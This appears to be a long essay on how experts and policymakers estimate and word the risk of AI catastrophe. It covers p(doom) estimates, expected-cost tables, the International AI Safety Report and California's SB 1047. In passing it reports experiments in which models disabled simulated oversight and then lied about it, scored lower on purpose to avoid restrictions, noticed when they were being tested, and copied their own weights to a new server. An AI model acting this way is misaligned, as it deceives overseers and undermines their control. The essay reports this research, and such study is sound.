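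They start with a rocket. Alice has pointed it at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob says that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle their argument, however precise it is in other respects. By the same reasoning, a model for testing the argument about AI needs at least these features:

- Human happiness or harm cannot be a ready-made label, as in a game where the AI's two moves are "help" and "harm".
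- The AI can alter or take apart nearly anything around it.
- Human extinction is a possible outcome.
- The AI has some way around its restrictions, such as persuading people, copying itself, tampering with the safeguards or doing something its designers did not foresee.

For a mathematical proof, the model must also be simple enough for experts to work out the AI's best strategy. Some versions of poker are that simple, but they leave out most of the features on the list. The real world has them all and is far too complex. A model simple enough to solve may therefore leave out whatever makes AI dangerous, so finding no danger in it would mean little. Testing the hypothesis directly by experiment would mean building a machine that might kill everyone.

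Kovarik and colleagues conclude only that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk. They have not proved that every adequate model is too complex, and they allow that researchers could study smaller parts of the question separately. Their hypothesis also concerns unlimited optimisation, which real machines may never approach. But if they are right about the difficulty, some uncertainty about misalignment will remain until someone builds the system in question, and a government that waits for the answer will get it too late.

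### The estimates of 2026

AI as Normal Technology republished the 2024 essay in autumn 2026. In a new preface, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that talk of p(doom) was influencing policy "to an unprecedented degree" and that the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. They did not accuse anyone of trying to mislead.

The Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave a widely reported estimate on 9 September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company was trying its best. He presented the figure as his personal belief, without a calculation. In October, TIME reported an estimate near 50% from Geoffrey Irving, another AI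 safety researcher.

Buck Shlegeris wrote in November that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would stop an ordinary person from living normally within a year. The person might be dead, enslaved, or caught up in a major war or a biological attack. He was responding to a new forecast from the AI Futures Project. The blogger Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the forecast was for an AI able to match the staff of an AI company sometime in 2027, which might then improve itself.

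Ranking Hubinger and Shlegeris by their percentages would compare different events, because Shlegeris's 20% for a single year includes wars and attacks that most people would survive. Hubinger's 10% is about 1% a year if spread evenly over the decade, a twentieth of Shlegeris's figure. If one in twenty of Shlegeris's bad outcomes were extinction, he would put extinction within the year at 1%, about the same as Hubinger's yearly figure.

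Shlegeris's short horizon has the advantage that everyone will know by November 2027 whether the event happened. If it doesn't happen, that will be only weak evidence against his estimate. Someone who thought 20% and 1% equally plausible beforehand would afterwards give about a 45% chance that 20% had been right, because the event was unlikely under either estimate. It would take several such forecasts to show much about his judgement.

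The philosopher Carissa Véliz describes prediction as an exercise of power. When people believe a forecast, they often act on it, and their actions can help make it come true. An AI company that convinces investors that superintelligence is coming will find it easier to raise the money to build it. The critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products seem more powerful and distracts from their ordinary harms.

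Wennerberg assumes that the safety researchers are sincere, and Coxon's accusation was not good publicity for the companies. People who forecast catastrophe may also want power over what others do, since many of them hope for new laws. These motives don't make an estimate false, but when outsiders can't check a number, they have good reason to ask who benefits if people believe it.

### The probability implied by a decision

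Governments have to decide what to do about AI whether or not they have a good estimate of the risk. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The rule's expected savings exceed its cost if the probability of the disaster is above 0.2%, since half of 0.2% of $1 trillion is $1 billion. An official who goes by expected loss and rejects the rule is treating the probability as lower than that, even if she says nobody can estimate it.

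The decision commits her only to a view on whether the risk is above or below a threshold, not to an exact number. That is much easier to defend, because someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% can agree that it is above 0.2%. She might reject the rule for reasons unrelated to probability, such as that it would violate a constitutional right. But if she says the danger is too uncertain to justify the cost, it is fair to ask how large the risk would have to be and why she thinks it is smaller.

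Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are not only unnecessary but "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). One reader asked how they could know this if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. They promised to argue the point in a later essay. A comparison of two policies can be sound even when nobody knows the level of risk under either, but without the promised argument their claim is as much a personal judgement as the forecasts they criticise.

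In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of Metaculus also defends the use of numbers. She argues that probabilities let people see who keeps getting forecasts of AI progress right, and that they can complement scenarios and predictions in words. A politician who says only that a disaster "could happen" can never be wrong. Giving a probability, such as 20%, at least lets people compare the politician with other forecasters over time, although extinction itself can't be used for that comparison.

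### Policies for a range of risks

A forecaster who is unsure can give a range, or a distribution like the one in *Dissolving AI Risk*. A government can then look for a policy that does reasonably well across that range. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader who questioned them on restrictions added that the policies should also help if the risk were high.

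As a hypothetical example, suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and its probability might be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Safeguards costing $5 billion would halve the probability, and a halt to AI development costing $300 billion would reduce it by nine tenths. The table adds the cost of each policy to the expected loss that remains.

| Policy | Total if the risk is 0.1% | Total if the risk is 10% |
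|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Safeguards | $10 billion | $505 billion |
| Halt | $301 billion | $400 billion |

At the low end of the risk range, no option costs less than the safeguards, and at the high end they cost $105 billion more than a halt. A halt could cost $291 billion more than the best option. A government that wanted to limit how much a wrong choice could cost would therefore choose the safeguards, without having to decide where in the range the true risk lies.

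The government would still have to decide where the range ends. If the risk could be as high as 30%, the total cost would be $1,505 billion with the safeguards and $600 billion with the halt, so the government would choose the halt. Planning for a range removes the need for an exact estimate, but people who disagree about the highest plausible risk may still disagree about the policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their approach resilience, which means preparing institutions to adapt quickly to harms that nobody can foresee. In a later guide on AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, so governments and companies have many chances to intervene between an invention and its effects. For example, a government worried about fraudulent emails written by AI would encourage better spam filters, safer browsers and staff training rather than try to stop models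 from writing emails.

They add that technical progress is easier to forecast than its social effects. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote a scenario that described later AI systems remarkably well, but he admits it was mostly wrong about their effects on society. Many people also expected that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, and the two men say in the guide that this had not happened. They think governments that rely on such predictions will prepare for the wrong harms.

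Resilience works well for harms that society can survive, because people can learn from one fraud and block the next. It is less suitable for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. The AI Futures Project compares resilience to protecting a computer with a good password, which is enough against ordinary criminals but useless against a determined foreign intelligence service. The group also thinks the most dangerous use of AI will be inside the AI companies, where AI systems will help build their successors, so outsiders may have few chances to intervene.

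Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement wouldn't overcome limits outside an AI system, such as needing other people's permission or having to run slow experiments. They also think that controlling AI systems, even misaligned ones, is not particularly hard. Whether resilience is enough therefore depends on how far an AI could get around those limits, which RAND and its critics also dispute.

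They declined to answer the AI Futures reply point by point because they felt the two sides were talking past each other. But they agreed to work on a joint statement with the reply's writers, and they plan to develop their existing tests of AI agents into an early warning system that would show when agents reach important levels of ability. Both sides could use such a system without first agreeing on a probability.

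### Scenario writers and underwriters

A policy that does well across a list of scenarios may fail in one that isn't on it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to keep extending the list. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. One group would write detailed scenarios to move events from the third class to the second, and insurance underwriters would separately estimate how often each event might happen and how much damage it would do.

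American insurers already do part of this for terrorism by estimating losses from attacks that have never happened. The government required them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta on a Tuesday morning in September 2023. It specified the street corner, the wind speed and the area affected.

Under the proposal, an agency would publish each AI scenario with the underwriters' estimates, commission another scenario, and revise the total expected loss as new scenarios and real incidents came in. If underwriters think an imagined attack would happen once in fifty years and cost $10 billion, it adds $200 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who works only from past events, and has a 30% chance of thinking of this attack, will underestimate the expected loss by an average of $140 million a year.

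Carpenter and colleagues keep the story writers and the underwriters apart so that the underwriters can approach each story sceptically. An underwriter who had no part in writing a story can more easily look past its details and decide that it would almost never happen. The method can therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal overlooked dangers.

A detailed scenario also shows where someone could interrupt it. In one example, a terrorist asks an AI system how to make a nerve agent from cheap ingredients, produces it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on twenty New York subway cars. Monitoring for such questions could alert the security services, who could check laboratories before the attack. These measures might be worth taking even if the underwriters could not agree on how likely the attack was.

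The underwriters would still be judging events without a reference class or a tested theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor criticise other forecasters for doing this. Carpenter and colleagues accept that past events cannot correct an estimate for an imagined one. Their basic model also treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack may encourage others. The scenario writers may favour familiar or dramatic ideas. Some scenarios might also have to stay secret, because a misaligned AI that read them could avoid the actions people were watching for.

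The method is best suited to disasters whose damage can be quantified. The underwriters could estimate how often human extinction might happen, but multiplying any frequency above zero by an infinite loss would make the risk outweigh every other concern. Carpenter and colleagues assume that expected losses are finite, and they warn regulators against imposing the strictest possible rules merely because someone has described a world-ending scenario.

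## How the International AI Safety Report words expert disagreement

Kapoor and Narayanan have also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which describes the danger from AI without giving it a number. It reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Governments commissioned the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it.

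The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) brought together 96 experts, some of whom disagree sharply. Kapoor was one of the writers, as was Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote the article attacking Yudkowsky and Soares's book as unfalsifiable. The senior advisers included Narayanan, but also Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of extinction.

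Thirty governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. The United States had a Commerce Department official on the first panel and is the only country from that panel missing from the second.

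Neither edition of the report contains policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for nominees from China, Saudi Arabia and Britain to advise on the same text.

### How the wording changed

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". It added that expert opinion could offer some guidance where research was scarce but could not replace it. The two full editions describe experts' views in more detail.

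| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the scenarios | "Hypothetical future scenarios" | "Hypothesised scenarios" |
| Meaning of loss of control | There is no clear path to regaining control | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
| Experts' views | Implausible, likely to occur, or of modest likelihood but severe enough to warrant attention | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention because of the severity |
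| Period | The next several years | None stated |
| Current AI systems | Lack the necessary capabilities | Show early signs of them, but not at the necessary level |

The experts who thought loss of control "likely to occur" no longer have a separate category. They are presumably now grouped with those who think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention, a phrase that could cover a 1% chance or a 90% chance. The International AI Safety Report doesn't explain the change, and the change is not evidence that anyone became less worried.

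The missing time horizon also makes the editions hard to compare. Someone who thinks loss of control is very improbable by 2030 and likely by 2100 would have called it implausible under the 2025 wording, but might not under the 2026 wording.

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues also write that some experts find human extinction through loss of control "plausible" and others "implausible". The words can refer to possibility or probability. A person who puts extinction at 2% might call it plausible because nothing rules it out, or implausible because it probably won't happen. Sceptics give both kinds of reason. Some argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities, while others expect people to notice dangerous behaviour and stop it.

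In the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio's team used "hypothetical" to mean only that the risk had not been observed. They did not infer that it was unimportant, and wrote that managing it could require "substantial advance preparation".

The team came closest to an estimate when it wrote that systems with the necessary abilities are "unlikely" within several years unless AI progress is extremely rapid, in which case nobody can rule them out. This helps readers who already have a view about the speed of progress. The 2026 chapter on loss of control has no equivalent statement.

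Other writers rely on these summaries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reproduces the three views from January 2025 in full, as evidence of a "lack of expert consensus".

### More evidence, vaguer likelihoods

Much of the first edition's evidence on dangerous capabilities came from tests of o1, an OpenAI model. Outside evaluators found that it had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", which means evading oversight to achieve a goal. Bengio's team also described mathematical models in which most of the goals a capable system could acquire in training would lead it to resist control. But some of the main models treat every way of generalising from training as equally likely, which is also a weakness of MIRI's argument about "nearly all goals".

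Two shorter updates followed in autumn 2025. The October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), described models that could tell when someone was testing them and change their behaviour. It gave no probability of loss of control and stressed that most of the evidence came from laboratories. The November update, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered safeguards and risk management.

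By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite several more experiments:

- Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight, then made false statements about what they had done.
- Models scored lower on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.
- One model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server.

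They also reported that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) still failed at long projects, and that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers to copy themselves onto.

The evidence had therefore grown while the wording about likelihood had become less specific. Both changes are compatible because the experiments concern early steps towards a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues write that nobody can yet reliably determine whether today's behaviour would develop into an actual loss of control. They used evidence published before December 2025, so the edition does not cover the incidents of 2026.

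### Acting early or waiting

Both editions of the International AI Safety Report say that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. If governments act early, they may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, and Bengio and colleagues add that bad measures can become entrenched. But if they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprepared.

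Made-up numbers can illustrate what the dilemma leaves open. Suppose a disaster would cost $800 billion, and measures costing $10 billion would halve the damage if taken early enough. The table gives the total cost in each case.

| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | $410 billion | $10 billion |
| Wait | $800 billion | Nothing |

Acting when there is no danger wastes $10 billion, while waiting when the danger is real costs an extra $390 billion. Acting has the lower expected cost if the danger is more than 2.5% likely.

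If the measures cost $200 billion instead, the two mistakes are equally expensive, and acting is better only if the probability is above 50%. If the measures cost $10 billion but don't work, waiting is better whether or not the danger is real. A government faces the evidence dilemma in all these cases, so it can't tell from the dilemma alone which mistake is worse. It also needs to know what the measures cost, whether they work and roughly how likely the danger is.

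Waiting is also less risky if a warning will come in time. Suppose that in the $10 billion example there is an even chance of a clear warning early enough for the measures to work just as well. Waiting would then cost $605 billion on average if the danger is real, and the probability of danger needed to justify acting now would rise from 2.5% to about 4.9%. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about this kind of warning. Bengio's team thinks waiting until the risk is clear might leave too little time if AI advances very quickly and systems commonly hide their aims.

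The 2025 edition describes two ways to ease the dilemma. Companies and governments can agree in advance on measures that take effect when particular evidence of danger appears, or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Agreeing in advance saves time only if the evidence appears before the harm. Requiring proof of safety, as the strong form of the precautionary principle does, avoids that problem but could delay harmless systems.

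### How climate scientists report uncertainty

According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the model for the report was the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC is the UN body that assesses climate science. Its authors use likelihood words with fixed meanings, including these:

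| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's likelihood, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. The rating depends on how good the evidence is and how much the experts agree. A scientist can be very confident that something is unlikely, or have little idea how likely it is. The IPCC normally uses a likelihood word only when its confidence is high.

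The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does not give every possible disaster a probability. Its 2021 report says that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 cannot be ruled out if emissions are very high. The report gives this low confidence because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave. Readers still learn what might happen, by when, under what condition and how weak the evidence is.

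Analysts have already used percentage bands for one AI risk. In their October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite a forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that by 2027 AI will "almost certainly (95-100% confidence)" make cyberattacks more effective and efficient. "Confidence" seems to mean probability, which the IPCC keeps separate from confidence. This forecast was much easier to make than one about loss of control, because criminals were already using AI and the date was close.

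A separate rating for the evidence would be easier to adopt. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* proposes labelling individual studies on a scale from "highly plausible" to "highly implausible", and calls a study "speculative" if it fails any of three measures of validity. These labels are closer to the IPCC's confidence ratings than to its likelihood terms. "Highly plausible" means a study gives good support to one element of the danger, not that loss of control is probable.

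A panel on AI could combine the two kinds of statement. For example, it might write that 2025 systems are very unlikely to cause a loss of control (high confidence), and that experts' estimates of the probability for 2035 systems range from below 1% to above 50% (low confidence).

However, the IPCC's lowest band would be too wide for extinction risks. A 0.9% chance of killing eight billion people equates to 72 million expected deaths and a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000, yet both count as "exceptionally unlikely". A scale for AI would need finer steps at the bottom, but forecasters have the least evidence for distinguishing between probabilities that small.

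### One per cent or fifty

There are good reasons not to publish a single probability of loss of control. If half the experts say 1% and half say 50%, the average is about 25%, which none of them believes. Newspapers would probably quote that average alone, as they did with the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers. People with opposite views might also be less willing to write a report together if they had to agree on a number.

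Experts may have different events in mind when they estimate the likelihood of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of the term in the literature on AI or in other safety-critical industries. The two editions of the International AI Safety Report define it differently, and the same expert could reasonably give a different probability for each definition.

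But a reader who learns only that experts disagree cannot tell whether the risk is 1% or 50%. In the earlier example, a government should take the $10 billion measures if the risk is 50% but wait if it is 1%. Readers also can't tell from the word "some" how many people hold each view. A health ministry would mislead patients if it told them only that some doctors believe in homeopathy and others don't.

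Surveys and tournaments have already measured how widely experts' estimates vary, and the International AI Safety Report could include that spread without endorsing any figure in it. Bengio and colleagues don't object to forecasts in general, and for the 2026 edition they worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

The present wording also doesn't show which questions the experts disagree on. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to how capable AI will become, whether it will tend to use its abilities against people, and where people will deploy it. Suppose Hana and Ivan estimate the probability that each condition for a loss of control will hold by 2050, given that the earlier ones do.

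| Condition | Hana | Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable enough | 10% | 80% |
| It tends to use its abilities this way | 20% | 70% |
| People deploy it where it can succeed | 50% | 90% |
| **Loss of control** | **1%** | **50%** |

If Hana came to agree with Ivan about capabilities, her estimate would rise only to 8%. Evidence of rapid progress would therefore leave most of their disagreement unresolved, and research on how AI systems behave might do more to reduce it. These numbers would have the same weaknesses as Carlsmith's, but policymakers could see from them which research to pay for.

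The International AI Safety Report therefore has strong reasons not to give a single official number, but only weak reasons not to give a range. It could specify the event and the date, show how many experts hold each view, and rate the evidence separately. Its own list of evidence gaps includes a lack of "uncertainty estimation" about how the relevant capabilities and behaviour will develop.

### The UN's scientific panel

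In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second international body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The panel has 40 members, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It published a preliminary report in July 2026.

The panel uses no likelihood scale in its executive summary. It writes that the gap between AI's rapidly improving capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without giving a probability or a date. The panel could adopt a scale in its first comprehensive report, which is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

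The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports a similar statement from Bengio, who said science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Like MIRI's argument about training, his statement gives no estimate of the size of the risk.

The panel also describes the evidence dilemma, but its summary emphasises only the risk that policymakers who wait for evidence may be too late to act on it. The summary doesn't mention that early measures can fail or do harm. When the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, presented the report, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That advice may be right, but it depends on a judgement about costs and probabilities, which the dilemma does not provide. A government could accept the panel's account and still need to know whether it was being asked to spend the equivalent of $10 billion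 or $200 billion.

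## The word "hypothetical" in the making of AI law

Legislators have to vote even when experts disagree, whereas a scientific panel can simply report the disagreement. From 2023 to 2025, Californians argued over whether the state should regulate AI to prevent disasters that had not yet happened. Opponents of regulation often called those disasters "hypothetical". Critics of a public statement about extinction had already used the word in the same way.

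### The 2023 statement on extinction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that called for making it "a global priority" to lower the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and put this danger in the same group as nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, hundreds of prominent people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

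The statement gave no probability and no date, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. Critics had no number to dispute and attacked the subject itself.

*Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) discusses two objections to concern about extinction by AI. The editors of the journal Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They contrasted extinction with "actual risks", by which they presumably meant risks that had already harmed someone. A Washington Post article called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". The Post was right that nobody had observed the harm, but "purely" and "fringes" also suggest that it is improbable, which needs a separate argument.

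Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, replies that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation's record of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI.

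Price gives a good reason to pay attention to a risk, but a legislator also has to consider the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms, which examine many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. A law that makes companies test their models is more like the emergency room, because a false alarm does little harm, but a law that bans the models needs stronger evidence.

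### The case that talk of extinction is a distraction

Some critics think that attention to extinction does harm in itself. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue this in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the social effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously but object to ranking risks by the expected number of lives lost, including future lives, because discrimination and surveillance would then never come first. If a trillion people might live in the future, a 1% chance of extinction counts as ten billion lost lives, more than everyone alive today.

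That is a fair criticism of people who base their priorities on the number of possible future lives, but not of everyone who worries about extinction. Timothy Gowers's calculation of expected lives saved, for example, counted only people alive now.

Loi and colleagues also think that formal models favour dangers with short, simple causal chains. They describe a longer route, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until a society can no longer cooperate against any large threat. This resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to an existential catastrophe. If this longer route is realistic, work on present harms also reduces the long-term danger, and the two concerns compete less than either side supposes.

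The competition for money is easier to see. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and argue that AI companies can support such research while avoiding responsibility for the harm they do now. But they don't show that the money would otherwise have gone to reducing AI's present harms. A funder who lost interest in extinction might choose a cause unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets.

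Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) surveyed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that almost none considered the chips, investment or political conditions on which powerful AI would depend. Many assumed that AI would come to equal or surpass humans. Bareis and colleagues call the resulting fears "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have instead of our actual ones. They add that attention is limited, so attention to one possible future leaves less for other problems.

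These are serious faults in the papers. But Bareis and colleagues left out books, blogs and reports, where much of the debate takes place, and a badly argued paper is not evidence that the danger is small. Their point about attention is stronger, because a legislature sits for a limited number of days.

The science writer Philip Ball objects to the source of the fears. After Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a political debate in autumn 2026, Ball wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had been allowed to set the terms of discussion. He thinks the best reply to its warnings addresses "the framing" rather than probabilities. He has a point, since being able to build an AI system doesn't make someone an expert on what it will do to society. But a legislator who accepts this still has to decide whether companies should test their models for dangerous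 abilities, and that depends partly on how likely the danger is.

Brookings takes the milder view that existential risk is real but less urgent than other problems. It repeats a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. One of its reasons was that AI agents were nowhere near doing research as well as a human technician, which is now out of date. Anyone who calls a risk less urgent because the technology is far off has to recheck that judgement as the technology improves.

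### An experiment with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run from February to June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and 1,500 British.

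Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ only in subject matter. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

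The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people rate it as less capable of causing immediate harms, and in the first experiment that rating rose by 0.18. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

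One result partly supported the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way for this result, which makes a true drop as large as 0.42 points unlikely.

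The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people dismiss other harms. But participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a legislature that spends a day on one bill cannot spend that day on another. An experiment with five headlines also can't measure the effect of years of news coverage.

Other research suggests that extinction isn't a very effective subject for campaigns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that the public becomes more concerned when it hears about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They write that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action.

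### What SB 1047 required

The same argument was tested in California's legislature. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, and both houses passed it by the end of August. The bill covered only models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some expensively modified versions of them. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that would have exceeded MIRI's proposed limit, used about a twenty-fifth of the bill's computation threshold.

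The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
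- other harms of comparable severity.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that included tests for these dangers. The developer could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm. From 2026 the developer would have needed an independent audit every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued it for breaking the rules.

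An earlier draft of the bill was stricter. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it allowed developers to declare a model safe if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it had a hazardous capability. Excluding a possibility is very hard, as RAND found when it tried to rule out extinction. The final wording required developers to judge how large the risk was, which moved the bill away from the strong form of the precautionary principle.

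Bareis and colleagues criticise the bill's aim of preventing harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Here both the models and the harm were hypothetical. But a safety rule that applies before training must cover models that do not exist yet, just as a building code covers houses not yet built.

### Who called the risks hypothetical

Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the best-known use of the word in a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She told him that his bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored "demonstrable" ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, and cited a paper led by Sayash Kapoor.

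Lofgren mainly used "hypothetical" to mean unobserved, since she contrasted it with "demonstrable". She treated the unobserved risks as less urgent but did not claim that they were improbable. Less than two years had passed since ChatGPT's release, which was too short a record to show that they were improbable.

She also complained that the bill relied on "hypothetical guidance", meaning safety standards that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet issued. Here "hypothetical" meant that the standards did not exist. This was a better objection, because a company cannot easily follow a standard before it is written.

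Lofgren, too, was predicting harms that had not been observed. She feared that companies would leave California or keep their models out of it, and called this "not entirely speculative" because Meta had recently withheld some AI systems from Europe. One precedent and some reasoning about incentives are reasonable evidence for a forecast. If such evidence is enough to take an economic danger seriously, it should be enough for a physical one.

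Others repeated or extended her complaint. Two days after her letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business group, praised her and said the bill "overly emphasizes hypothetical risks", meaning less urgent ones, while neglecting issues like misinformation. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a technology trade association, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because there were no examples of people using such models to cause mass casualties. A few lines later, it treated the harms as practically impossible, citing research that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". Even if correct, that research concerned existential risk, and the bill also covered attacks far too small to cause extinction.

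The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill without using the word "hypothetical". Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, argued that it would punish developers for uses they could not foresee and discourage them from sharing models. She also objected to its priorities, complaining that it did not address "potential harms" such as bias and deepfakes. Both had already hurt people, so she was using "potential" to describe observed harms.

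The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the bill required developers only to take reasonable precautions against a few severe harms, not to predict every use. Li's objection to a "kill switch" was also too broad. Amendments had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", so a company would not have had to shut down copies that other people had downloaded (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

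### What the bill's supporters answered

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren that his bill dealt with "severe and very tangible risks", such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks, and that existential risks were not its focus. As evidence of the tangible risks, he cited warnings from national security experts, AI companies' own statements about weapons, and biologist Kevin Esvelt's opinion that AI models would soon be able to create new pathogens.

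This answered the charge that the bill was about extinction, but not that the harms it covered were unobserved. Wiener called the risks "well-documented", but the documents recorded experts' concerns and the models' growing abilities, not an AI-assisted attack on that scale. He later told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that these were "harms that people are trying to perpetrate today". People do try to build chemical weapons and attack power grids, but nobody had observed an AI model turn an attempt that would have failed into one that caused mass casualties.

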